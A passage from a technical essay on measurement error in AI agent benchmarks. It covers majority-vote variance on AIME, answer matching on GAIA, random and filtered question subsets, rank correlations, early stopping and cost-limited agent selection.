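The bounds differ in size, but in both of them halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. In the formula from Nguyen and colleagues, that number also depends on how large the two answers' probabilities are. The formula replaces δ²/2 with (√p₁ − √p₂)², which is about seven times larger for probabilities of 10% and 5% than for 52.5% and 47.5%. A five-point lead is therefore much easier to detect when most of the other attempts are scattered over many different answers.

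Across a benchmark, majority voting settles most questions after a few votes, but the few close ones need far more. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 votes gave 97% of the accuracy they eventually reached on MATH, and 16 votes gave the same share on GSM8K. Pass@k kept rising with more attempts because it counts a question as solved even if only one attempt is correct.

### One result from 65 attempts

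If an agent has a 52% chance of answering a two-option question correctly on each attempt, a majority vote over 65 attempts is correct about 63% of the time. The vote scores either 0 (wrong) or 1 (correct), so its standard deviation is √(0.63 × 0.37), or 0.48. The average score of the same 65 attempts has a standard deviation of only √(0.52 × 0.48 / 65), or 0.06.

The two differ because the share of correct attempts is typically between 46% and 58%, and the vote depends only on whether that share is above 50%. Changing one or two attempts can flip the result from wrong to right. Increasing the number of votes to 512 raises the chance of a correct result to 82%, but the standard deviation is still 0.39.

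Voting also magnifies small real improvements. If a new version of the agent raises its chance of answering this question correctly from 48% to 52%, pass@1 rises by 4 points and maj@65 by 25. The larger gain is harder to detect, because voting increases the noise by a larger factor than the gain. Detecting it is as hard as detecting the pass@1 gain with a third of the attempts discarded.

Clear questions behave very differently. With an 80% chance of a correct answer, 65 votes are almost certain to be right, so voting removes practically all the run noise. For a whole set of n questions,

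variance of one maj@k score = (sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) over the questions) / n²

and averaging R independent votes divides this by R. The number of attempts, k, appears nowhere in the formula except through its effect on each qᵢ.

Suppose that on four of the 30 questions in an AIME set, a single run and a majority vote over 65 runs each have a 50% chance of being correct, and that on the other 26 the vote gives the same result every time. The variance of the majority-vote accuracy is then 4 × 0.25 / 30², which gives a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If a single run has either a 90% or a 10% chance of answering each of the other 26 questions correctly, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and the average accuracy of 65 runs has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The vote is less noisy than a single run but about four times as noisy as the pass@1 estimate from the same 1,950 attempts.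 Two repeats of the whole vote would differ by at least two questions, or 6.7 points, 29% of the time.

These figures are for accuracy on the same 30 questions. As an estimate of accuracy on similar questions, a single maj@k score of M has a standard error of √(M(1 − M)/n), just as a single run does. Voting can increase the noise from the choice of questions, because it pushes the agent's chance of answering each question correctly towards 0 or 1, as a temperature of zero does.

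### Estimating maj@k

The most direct way to measure this noise is to repeat the whole vote with new attempts. Wang, Wei and colleagues did this ten times with 40 attempts each, and found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. Their test sets were much larger than AIME, which greatly reduces the noise. With the same proportion of evenly balanced questions as in the AIME example, a vote on 1,300 questions would also have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

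If maj@8 has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, detecting a true 3-point gain with 80% power requires running the vote 20 times per agent, or 160 attempts at every question. With the same standard deviation, maj@64 would require 1,280 attempts, though fewer would be enough if the larger vote settled some of the close questions.

Resampling takes less compute than generating new attempts for every vote. The evaluator collects a pool of N attempts per question, draws k of them at random, takes the vote, and repeats the draw many times. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew 512 attempts from a pool of 4,096 for each problem and averaged the results of 64 such draws. Generating new attempts for all 64 votes would have required 32,768 attempts per problem.

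But the draws overlap, so they are not independent repeats. Two draws of 512 attempts from a pool of 4,096 share 64 attempts on average, and with a smaller pool the overlap can be nearly total. The spread between draws then reflects which attempts each draw leaves out. It does not measure the chance variation in the pool itself, which affects all the draws alike.

The next table shows the size of the problem for one evenly balanced question, with 100 draws from a pool of 64 attempts and no attempt repeated within a draw. The third column is what an evaluator would report after dividing the spread by √100. The last column is the standard deviation of the average across repeats of the whole procedure with new pools.

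| Votes per draw | Spread between draws | Reported standard error | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 48 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the error is as large as it can be, because the evaluator has only one independent vote. It appears to be zero because every draw is the whole pool, so the vote always comes out the same.

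The problem is milder when the pool is eight times the size of each draw, as in *Deep Think with Confidence*. On an evenly balanced question, the actual standard error of the average is about 0.15, but treating the 64 draws as independent gives 0.06. The 64 draws are equivalent to about 11 independent votes. An evaluator can get a more realistic error estimate by splitting the pool into eight separate blocks of 512, taking a vote in each, and using the spread between the eight results.

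The plug-in multinomial method treats each answer's share of the N attempts as its true probability and puts these shares into the multinomial formula, so it needs no draws. Lewkowycz and colleagues use this model in their appendix and limit it to cases where k is much smaller than N. They note that it gives zero probability to any answer that never appeared. Nguyen and colleagues similarly estimate each question's answer probabilities from 80 attempts and put them into their bounds.

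If k is close to N, the plug-in estimate is biased as well as noisy. On a question with two possible answers and a 60% chance of the right one, a majority vote over 65 attempts is correct 95% of the time. Plug-in estimates from 65 attempts would average 88%, because some of the estimated probabilities fall near or below one half. With 520 attempts, the average would be 94%. Averaging over draws without replacement avoids this bias but not the hidden error in the table.

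### Votes on AIME

Fu and colleagues measured both pass@1 and maj@512 for several open models. They don't report the standard deviation between draws for maj@512, but each average implies a minimum, which the last column shows. Each draw produces a whole number of correct answers on AIME, so an average of 24.7 out of 30 is possible only if some draws gave 24 or fewer and others 25 or more.

| Model and contest | Pass@1 | Maj@512 | Average correct of 30 | Smallest possible SD of one vote |
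|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 83.0% | 86.7% | 26.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 24.7 | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 85.3% | 25.6 | 1.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 24.0 | 0.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 91.9% | 96.7% | 29.0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 29.1 | 1.0 point |

In the first row, voting may have removed the run noise entirely. But as an estimate of accuracy on questions like those in AIME 2024, a single majority-vote score of 86.7% has a standard error of 6.2 points. In the second and third rows, the result on at least one question still varied between draws, even with 512 votes. A second table in the paper gives the Qwen3-32B score on AIME 2024 as 84.8% instead of 85.3%. Two averages of 64 draws could easily differ by that much if the vote was about as likely to be right as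 wrong on about four questions.

The paper's own method discards attempts in which the model's token probabilities suggest low confidence. Keeping the most confident tenth, about 51 of the 512 attempts, raised DeepSeek-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 86.7% to 93.3%. Averaging 64 draws makes the gain on those 30 questions quite certain, but it amounts to only two more correct answers.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, used far fewer votes and repeated each one five times. These are their results for plain voting on AIME 2025, with the standard deviation across the five trials.

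| Model | 2 votes | 4 votes | 8 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.3% ± 4.7 | 68.0% ± 3.4 | 68.7% ± 5.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.7% ± 2.5 | 73.3% ± 2.1 | 74.0% ± 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.7% ± 4.9 | 47.3% ± 4.4 | 46.7% ± 2.1 |

If ties were broken fairly, the first column estimates pass@1, and eight votes added between 3 and 6 points. The noise hardly fell. The standard deviations seem to have been calculated by dividing by five instead of four, which makes them about 11% too low. Corrected, the typical standard deviation across the three models is 4.7 points with two votes and 4.1 with eight. That difference means little with only five trials, but AIME scores clearly still vary a lot with eight votes.

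That matters for the paper's comparison with its own method, ThinkMerge, which averages the token scores of several parallel attempts while writing one shared answer. With eight attempts on Qwen3-14B, ThinkMerge scored 78.0% and voting scored 74.0%. The standard error of this difference from run noise alone is about 2.6 points, so the 4-point gain is only about 1.5 standard errors.

### Votes on GAIA

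Before counting votes, an evaluator has to decide which answers are the same. This is easy for AIME, where answers are integers, but two correct answers to a GAIA question may be worded differently.

If five attempts at the earlier GAIA question about Greenland's population return "56,000", "56000", "56 thousand", "57000" and "57000", three are correct. But a program that compares the exact text will count one vote for each correct spelling and two for 57000, so 57000 wins. More attempts would not help if the correct answers kept splitting this way. For example, if 30% of all attempts give the correct answer in one spelling and 20% give it in another, a wrong answer with 35% will win as the number of attempts grows, even though half of the attempts are correct.

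Normalizing commas and units as the official scorer does would remove some of these splits. Names are harder. Matching "St. Petersburg" with "Saint Petersburg" takes a separate rule or a language model, which may group the same answers differently another time. The grouping must also work without the reference answer, or the score will depend on information that a user of the agent wouldn't have.

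Wang, Wei and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but suggested that it could be extended to free text with a good measure of whether two answers agree. Wang, Du and colleagues call voting ill-defined on GAIA, which seems too strong because GAIA's answers are short and each question has a single reference answer. The claim fits code or long reports better, because two good attempts at those almost never match.

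They tested ThinkMerge on 103 of GAIA's text-only questions with WebSailor, a family of web-search agents, but they report no vote score for GAIA. These are the scores when the agent merges two, four or eight attempts.

| Agent | Single attempt | 2 merged | 4 merged | 8 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-3B | 32.2% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| WebSailor-7B | 35.5% | 34.0% | 41.3% | 36.9% |
| WebSailor-32B | 46.6% | 48.6% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

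The smallest agent's collapse is far too large to be noise, but the other two agents' gains are less certain. The single-attempt scores are averages of five runs, but several of the merged scores can't be. For example, 41.26% of 103 questions is 42.5 correct answers, which is possible for an average of two runs but not of five. If these agents vary as much from run to run as the GPT-4o and GPT-5 search agents did, the score from one run on 103 questions has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The changes in the 7B agent's score, from 34.0% to 41.3% to 36.9%, look at least partly like noise, and quoting only the best of the three scores exaggerates the gain.

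Plain voting should be less noisy on GAIA than on AIME once the answers are matched. If the vote were equally likely to be right or wrong on ten of the 165 questions, and settled on the rest, the standard deviation would be 1.0 point. Cost is a bigger obstacle. A single 16-vote score takes 2,640 attempts, which would cost about $27,000 at the highest price on the *GAIA Benchmark* page.

### Comparing a vote with a single attempt

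In the AIME results from Fu and colleagues, voting raised the same model's score by 3.7 to 8.4 points. A paper that compares its own agent's maj@k with a competitor's pass@1 can therefore report a gain of typical published size even if its agent is no better. More runs would make the estimate of that gain more precise but would not correct the misleading comparison.

Lewkowycz and colleagues report GSM8K scores for the largest versions of PaLM and Minerva that show how much the choice matters.

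| Model | One greedy answer | Maj@40 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Minerva | 58.8% | 78.5% |

Minerva leads PaLM by 2.3 points when each model answers once and by 4.1 when each takes a majority vote over 40 answers. Comparing Minerva's majority vote with PaLM's single answer would give Minerva a lead of 22 points, while comparing PaLM's majority vote with Minerva's single answer would put PaLM ahead by 15.6. On MATH, the paper's main results table lists Minerva's majority-vote score of 50.3% alongside 19.1% for an OpenAI model that answered once. The same table gives Minerva's single-answer score as 33.6%, which means voting accounts for more than half of the 31-point gap.

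Comparing a majority vote over 40 answers with one greedy answer is reasonable when the claim is about voting itself, as it was for Wang, Wei and colleagues. The comparison shows how much the extra 39 attempts improve accuracy. If the claim is about a new model or scaffold, both agents should have the same number of votes.

The number after the @ sign can also understate how many attempts were made. In one variant tested by Wang, Du and colleagues, the model makes 64 attempts, but only the eight shortest solutions count in the vote. Qwen3-4B scored 75.3% on AIME 2025 this way, against 68.7% for an ordinary vote over eight attempts. Both results are listed under K = 8, although the first took eight times as many attempts. The preference for short solutions probably does help, because ordinary voting gained little beyond eight votes in the same paper, but the fair test would be to compare the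 variant with a vote over all 64. The same problem arises when an agent's scaffold votes internally before submitting an answer, since even its pass@1 then reflects several attempts.

When agents differ in size, comparing them at equal compute can be better than comparing them at equal votes. Wu and colleagues did this and found that the 7-billion-parameter version of the model Llemma beat the 34-billion-parameter version on the same compute budget until the smaller one had used 128 attempts per question. A small agent with many votes may be the best choice for a user with a fixed compute budget, but readers can judge that only if a paper reports each agent's pass@1, its number of attempts, and the compute those attempts used.

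## Running only part of a benchmark to save money

One run of an agent on GAIA's 165 public questions cost a median of about $140 and at most $2,829 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected these prices from 32 agents. Ten runs would cost about $1,400 at the median price and $28,290 at the maximum. Many evaluators therefore run only some of the questions, which adds error because the chosen questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

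### What a GAIA run costs

The median price works out to $0.85 per question, but prices range from $0.05 to $17.14 depending on the model and scaffold. Prices for newer models show a similar spread. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for one pass over GAIA with the OpenHands scaffold: $122 for GPT-5.5, $297 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1,305 for Claude 5.

Detecting a 3-point difference between two agents on GAIA takes seven runs of each. Those 14 runs would cost about $2,000 at the median price. At the highest price they would cost $39,600, about as much as Kapoor and colleagues spent on 21,730 attempts across their nine benchmarks.

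Published prices are sometimes wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the cost of 333 runs from the leaderboard's token logs. The median published price matched their figure, but the worst was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the logs counted cached text twice. Other prices were based on old price lists. The $2,829 price excludes any discount for cached text. The highest price on the *GAIA Benchmark* page is lower, at nearly $1,700.

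### More questions or more runs?

Suppose an evaluator can afford B attempts in total and divides them into T runs of n questions, so that B = nT. The variance formula for new questions becomes

variance = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / B

The second term, run noise, is the same however the evaluator divides the attempts, but the first term shrinks as n grows. The best plan is therefore to use as many questions as possible and run each one fewer times.

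The table shows this for 330 attempts, which cost about $280 at the median price. It uses the variances implied by the 64-attempt study of GPT-5 with search, 0.183 between questions and 0.065 within them. Errors are in percentage points.

| Questions | Runs | Question noise | Run noise | Standard error for new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 7.6 |
| 66 | 5 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
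| 110 | 3 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 165 | 2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

Mustahsan and colleagues give the same rule and illustrate it with 400 attempts. If the variance between questions is five times the variance within questions, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. The measured ratio for GPT-5 on GAIA is closer to three, which would make the standard error 67% lower.

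The rule stops helping once the evaluator has used all 165 public questions, because the only option left is to add more runs. After two runs of the full set, eight more would cost another $1,120 at the median price and reduce the standard error for new questions from 3.6 to 3.4 points. They help more with a claim about only these 165 questions, reducing the standard error from 1.4 to 0.6 points.

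Each year's AIME has only 30 questions. An evaluator with 90 attempts could run one year's contest three times or three years' contests once each. For a model like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the standard error of its estimated accuracy on new problems would be 7.3 points with one year's contest and 4.8 points with three, assuming the years are equally hard. However, the model may have seen the older problems in training.

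A claim about agent tasks in general may require more benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliably an evaluation ranks models on such tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. It projects that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise this reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Someone who only wants to know how well an agent answers GAIA-style questions doesn't need the extra benchmarks.

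Running each question once gives the smallest error for a given number of attempts, but it can't show how much of that error is run noise. A second run of every question is enough for a rough estimate.

### The error of a random subset

An agent's score on a random subset of a benchmark's questions will usually differ from its score on the full set. The size of this error depends on how much of the benchmark is left out.

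Let V be the variance of the agent's success probabilities pᵢ across all N questions. If the draws were independent, their average would have variance V/n. But the evaluator never draws the same question twice, so each easy question drawn leaves slightly fewer easy ones for later draws. This gives any two draws a covariance of −V/(N − 1), because the N probabilities have a fixed total. Adding up the n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and dividing by n² gives

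variance from the choice of questions = (V / n) × (N − n) / (N − 1)

For a benchmark of this size, the last factor is almost exactly 1 − n/N, the share of questions left out. This factor, called the finite-population correction, is close to 1 for a small subset and zero for the full set. Run noise adds another σ_w²/(nT).

The next table applies the formula to one run of GPT-5 with search. The errors, in percentage points, are for its accuracy on all 165 public questions.

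| Questions run | Cost at median price | Error from the choice of questions | Run noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $17 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 10.6 |
| 50 | $42 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 82 | $70 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 103 | $87 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 165 | $140 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Running half the questions halves the cost but more than doubles the error. Running that half twice costs the same as one full run but has an error of about 3.9 points, nearly double the full run's.

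The study by Mustahsan and colleagues provides a test of this formula. GPT-5 with search scored 59.4% on their random sample of 50 questions, against 55.2% on all 165. With 64 attempts per question, run noise is negligible, so nearly all of the 4.2-point gap comes from which questions were in the sample. The formula gives a standard error of about 5.0 points, so a gap of this size is ordinary. Still, a reader who saw only the 50-question score would have overestimated the agent's accuracy by more than the gains many papers report.

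Comparing two agents on the same subset removes some of this error. GPT-4o with search also scored slightly higher on the 50 questions (21.6%) than on the full set (20.4%), so GPT-5's lead grew by only 3.0 points, from 34.8 to 37.9.

Drawing the right number of questions from each GAIA level would hardly have helped, because differences between the levels account for only about 2% of the variance between questions for GPT-5.

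### Single levels

The formula applies only if the evaluator draws the questions at random. Many subsets in use are defined by difficulty or question type, which can shift the score in a consistent direction, and more runs don't correct that shift.

The simplest way to run only part of GAIA is to leave out whole levels. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) uses Levels 1 and 2, which have 139 public questions, and excludes Level 3 to limit the scope. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* uses only 27 questions, all from Level 1. Both papers state what they left out, so readers can avoid comparing their scores with results on the full set.

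The table below shows how the level mix affects the overall scores of five agents, calculated from their scores on each level. Dastidar reports that Leni answered 44 of 53 questions correctly on Level 1, 65 of 86 on Level 2 and 15 of 26 on Level 3. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) presents NIS-Agent, a web research agent. Alita and Memento were at the top of the GAIA leaderboard in June 2025, according to *Memento* (2025). The third column weights each agent's level scores by the level mix of a popular 103-question subset.

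| Agent | All 165 questions | Mix of the 103-question set | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 55.2% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| NIS-Agent with GPT-4o | 61.8% | 64.1% | 66.9% | 81.1% |
| Leni | 75.2% | 76.3% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| Alita | 87.3% | 87.7% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| Memento (pass@3) | 87.9% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

Leaving out Level 3 raises these scores by 2 to 5 points. The increase differs between agents, so the choice of levels can also change a comparison. Memento leads Alita by one question on the full set and by five on Levels 1 and 2, but on Level 3 it is four questions behind. (Memento's score also counts the best of three attempts, which makes any close comparison doubtful.)

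### Text-only questions

Researchers who study web search often remove the GAIA questions that come with files a text-based agent can't use. The most common subset, with 103 questions, appears in *WebThinker* (2025), *MCP-Flow* (2025), the *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), *ReThinker* (2026) and the ThinkMerge experiments described earlier.

According to *ReThinker*, the set has 39 questions from Level 1, 52 from Level 2 and 12 from Level 3. That puts 12% of its questions in the hardest level, compared with 16% of the full public set. As the table shows, this easier mix alone adds 0.4 to 2.3 points to the five agents' scores. These figures don't account for how hard the text-only questions are within each level, which could raise or lower a score.

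"Text-only" can mean a different set from these 103 questions. *KAIJU* (2026) removes 38 questions that need images or other media and keeps 127. Its scores by level are consistent with 42 Level 1, 66 Level 2 and 19 Level 3 questions, almost the same mix as the full set. If the 127 include all 103, the smaller set leaves out another three questions from Level 1, 14 from Level 2 and seven from Level 3.

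Small subsets also make differences on a single level look more dramatic. *KAIJU* highlights a Level 3 score of 21.1% for an agent that gathers information in parallel, against 0% for a standard agent that takes one step at a time. The first agent answered four of the 19 questions correctly and the second answered none. The difference is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.125).

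Results from different sets often end up in the same table. *WebThinker* lists its agent's 48.5% on the 103-question subset beside the 67.4% that OpenAI published for its Deep Research agent on the full set. Weighting OpenAI's scores for each difficulty level by the subset's mix of levels would raise its average to 68.6%. That 1.2-point change is small compared with the 18.9-point gap between the agents.

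The comparison in *From Inertia to Objectivity* is closer. The paper presents NIS-Agent's 72.7% on all 165 questions, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as better than the 68.3% of WebExplorer, an agent tested on the 103 questions. A symbol in the table marks the smaller set. The mix of levels puts NIS-Agent at a disadvantage, since its level scores would average 74.4% with the smaller set's mix. But the two agents answered different sets of questions, so the size of the lead is unknown. WebExplorer's score may be an average over several runs, because a single run on 103 questions could score 67.96% or 68.93% but nothing in between.

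Anyone with an agent's question-level results on the full set can fix this without new runs by scoring only the 103 shared questions.

### Questions chosen after seeing the results

Removing questions because an agent failed them raises its score. Suppose an agent answers 91 of GAIA's 165 questions correctly, or 55.2%. If its developers discard ten failed questions because a tool crashed or a page didn't load, the score becomes 91 out of 155, or 58.7%. Some removals may be justified, but the developers would have to apply the same rule to questions the agent got right despite a fault, and to every other agent in the comparison.

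A sensible rule for choosing tasks can also cause this bias. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores each model's teamwork only on tasks it can solve alone, so that a lack of basic ability doesn't count as poor teamwork. Weaker models therefore skip more tasks, and the tasks that more models fail alone also tend to be harder in the teamwork test. To measure the effect, the researchers hid a weaker model's results on tasks that another weaker model had failed alone. Over 155 such pairs, the average on the remaining tasks was 1.2 points too high. A statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of the missing tasks reduced the error to 0.4 points.

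### Keeping the questions of medium difficulty

Running questions that every agent solves or every agent fails costs money without helping to rank the agents. Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on questions that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The idea comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics used to design exams. In its simplest model, the information a question gives about a test-taker's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The information is highest when p is 50% and falls to half its maximum when p is about 15% or 85%.

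On GAIA the filter keeps 82 of the 165 questions and saves about $70 per run at the median price. Ndzomga tested how well the smaller set reproduces the ranking of the leaderboard's agents, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.956 when Ndzomga chose the questions without using the tested agent's results, 0.926 when the tested agents used a scaffold whose results had not been used to choose the questions, and 0.974 when agents were added in chronological order.

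On GAIA, a random subset does almost as well as the filter. With the same number of questions, 77 on average, random draws had a mean correlation of 0.938, against 0.946 for the filter. The standard deviation between draws was 0.015, so a fair number of random subsets would beat the filter. Ndzomga objects that an evaluator makes only one draw and could be unlucky. The worst draw had a correlation of 0.872. This risk is a reason to prefer the filter when past results are available for free, but the filter's average benefit on GAIA is small. The benefit is larger on some other benchmarks, such as Online Mind2Web, a set of web browsing tasks, where the filter averaged 0.921 and random draws 0.808.

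The filter has drawbacks that a random draw avoids. Finding the medium-difficulty questions requires first running five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and Ndzomga recommends about 15 agents for stable results. The score on the filtered questions is also not an estimate of the full score, because the easiest and hardest questions are missing. Ndzomga advises publishing either rankings alone or a predicted full score with its uncertainty.

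The selected questions also go out of date as agents improve. By June 2026 the best entry on GAIA's official leaderboard had reached 93%. An agent at that level will solve most of the questions that older agents found moderately difficult, so two such agents will differ mainly on the hard questions, which the filter removed. Ndzomga recognises that a large jump in ability can make the selection obsolete and recommends occasional full runs to check.

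The fraction of tasks needed varies by benchmark. In *CUA-Speedrun* (2026), Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of computer-use tasks that kept the rank correlation at 0.95 or more. Their method picks tasks whose pattern of successes and failures across agents resembles that of the full benchmark. It needed only 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, but 52 of the 63 in its successor, OSWorld 2.0.

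### What a rank correlation of 0.95 allows

A correlation of 0.95 sounds as if the smaller set hardly changes anything. But a paper that claims a gain usually compares two agents of similar accuracy, and a correlation over 32 agents reveals little about any one pair. Without ties, Spearman's formula for m agents is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the number of places an agent moves between the two rankings. With 32 agents, swapping the first and second lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9996. Swapping every neighbouring pair, so that first changes places with second, third with fourth and so on, lowers it only to 0.994. A subset could get all 16 of those close comparisons wrong and still have a nearly perfect correlation. At 0.95, agents typically move by about three places.

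The correlation is high because most pairs of agents on a leaderboard are easy to rank. A subset will nearly always rank an agent with 60% accuracy above one with 20%. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, shows errors more directly because, without ties, (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order. Ndzomga reports a τ of 0.80 for the best methods in the hardest test, averaged over benchmarks, and points out that this means 90% of pairs are in the right order. Among 32 agents there are 496 pairs, so about 50 would be in the wrong order, presumably most of them between agents with similar accuracy.

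Part of the correlation is also automatic, because the full score includes the results on the subset. If all 32 agents were equally good and differed only by luck, their scores on a random half of the questions would still correlate at about 0.7 with their full scores.

Testing on a subset of questions can reverse the ranking of two close agents. Suppose that in one full run each on GAIA, they disagree on 41 questions and the new agent is ahead by five, a gain of 3 points. On a random half of those results, the new agent would be ahead about 73% of the time, tied 9% and behind 18%. The five-question lead is itself well within the variation between full runs, so even a subset that preserves it may only be reproducing a chance result.

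### When can a comparison stop early?

In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) studied more directly how much of a benchmark two agents have to complete before the winner is clear. The study replayed finished evaluations from public records, revealing the tasks in random order. After a given share of the tasks, a rule based on bootstrap resampling determines that agent A is ahead of agent B by more than a chosen margin, determines that it isn't, or leaves the comparison unresolved.

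Huang counts a share of the benchmark as sufficient if the rule contradicts the full benchmark in at most 5% of cases in each direction and leaves at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. The tasks seen so far must also cover every group in the benchmark, such as each code repository in SWE-bench. The table shows the smallest sufficient share for each of three margins.

| Benchmark | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
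|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (fixing software) | over 95% | 55% | 35% |

GAIA was not among the benchmarks, and the range from 15% to over 95% is too wide to support an estimate for GAIA. The tau-bench result comes from only four agents.

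The rule's main problem was unresolved comparisons rather than wrong decisions. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified complete, it already met its error target but had left 94% of comparisons unresolved. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks complete.

That last figure partly reflects the rule itself. Suppose agent A is ahead by ten tasks after 285 of 300, and the agents disagree on about a quarter of tasks. The remaining 15 tasks would typically move the lead by only about two, so the final order is practically certain. But the bootstrap treats the 285 tasks as a sample from an unlimited supply, so it gives the lead a standard deviation of about eight tasks and leaves the comparison unresolved. The rule is too strict for predicting the result of the completed benchmark, which is how Huang uses it. It would be appropriate for deciding whether A is better on tasks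 like these, because a ten-task lead is not statistically significant even when all 300 tasks have been run.

Running only the cheapest quarter of tau-bench's tasks cost 11.5% as much as running the full benchmark, but in every case it left the customer-service areas poorly covered. It also missed four of the five comparisons in which one agent led by more than 5 points on the full benchmark.

### Choosing an agent on a budget

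Unlike a researcher trying to prove a gain, a company buying an agent may not care which of two similar agents it gets, as long as the agent is good and the price is acceptable. Srinivasan and Menzies studied the buyer's problem with records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, including 35 runs on GAIA.

Even among complete GAIA runs, 32% of the 595 pairs had no significant difference in accuracy after a correction for the large number of tests. The researchers also listed, in order of price, the runs that no cheaper run could match in accuracy. For seven of the nine steps up this list, the improvement was not statistically significant. In their simulation, the true gap between two agents had to be 13.3 points to give an 80% chance of detecting it with one run of each. This is more than the 8 points given earlier for one run each, because their test includes question noise. With only half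 the questions, the gap would have to be about 19 points.

They then compared ways of spending a limited budget. The target was to pick, in 80% of cases, an agent within the buyer's price limit whose accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best affordable one. The cheapest method on GAIA was successive halving, which works in rounds:

1. spend about the same small amount on each agent;
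2. drop the half with the lower accuracy so far;
3. repeat with the remaining agents.

Successive halving saves money because it stops testing weak agents early. It reached the target for $1,172, while a version of the medium-difficulty filter needed $4,175. Running all the agents on the same random questions failed to reach the target even at 40% of the cost of a complete evaluation. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving picked the highest-scoring affordable agent 79% of the time on GAIA, and its affordable choices were on average 0.8 points behind the best.

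Those prices assume that the evaluator knows what each attempt will cost before paying for it, which is rarely possible with agents. Without that knowledge, a different method was cheapest on GAIA. The target is also lenient, since any agent that the benchmark can't distinguish from the best meets it. On a small benchmark, that can include clearly worse agents.

The winner's score from successive halving is a poor basis for a published claim. An agent advances through each round partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high, as it does when a team reports the best of several runs. The finalists may also have answered different questions. A researcher could use successive halving to choose between versions of an agent, then run the winner and the baseline from scratch on the full benchmark.

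Filtering by difficulty can distort cost estimates too. On the SWE-bench tasks, the hardest issues cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for medium-difficulty ones. Srinivasan and Menzies estimated the price of a full run from medium-difficulty tasks alone, and their estimate was about 20% too low. Adding a small random sample of tasks, used only to measure cost, removed almost all of this bias.

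### Stopping individual attempts

Another way to save money is to start every question but cut some attempts short. Shi and colleagues train a program on records of earlier agents to predict, from an attempt's steps so far, whether it will succeed. For example, an agent that keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error is likely to fail. Once the prediction is certain enough, the program stops the attempt and records the predicted result.

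On SWE-bench Verified, the method saved 26% of the steps and changed agents' scores by 1.1 points on average. On two other benchmarks, it saved 13% to 25% of the steps and changed scores by up to about 2 points on average. Shi and colleagues did not test it on GAIA.

The agent attempts every question, so there is no error from choosing a subset. But the prediction errors are as large as some reported gains, and more runs may not average them out. The program learns from older agents, so it could stop a new agent that would have recovered from a mistake the older ones couldn't fix. The evaluation would then miss that improvement.

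## Errors that more runs cannot average away

Suppose an agent can solve 99 of GAIA's 165 public questions, or 60%, and also finds leaked answers to ten questions it would otherwise fail. Its score will average 66.1%. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, ten runs give a 95% margin of 1.2 points, so its developers could report 66.1% plus or minus 1.2. That whole interval is well above the agent's real accuracy of 60%, and more runs would narrow it without correcting the error.

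The leak causes a bias, an error that pushes every run in the same direction. If b is the bias and s is the standard deviation between runs, the typical total error of an average over T runs is √(b² + s²/T). In this example, the error is 6.4 points after one run and 6.1 after ten. Scaffolds, failure rules, marking, leaked answers, and a fixed temperature or type of hardware can all bias a comparison.

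### Five models in three scaffolds

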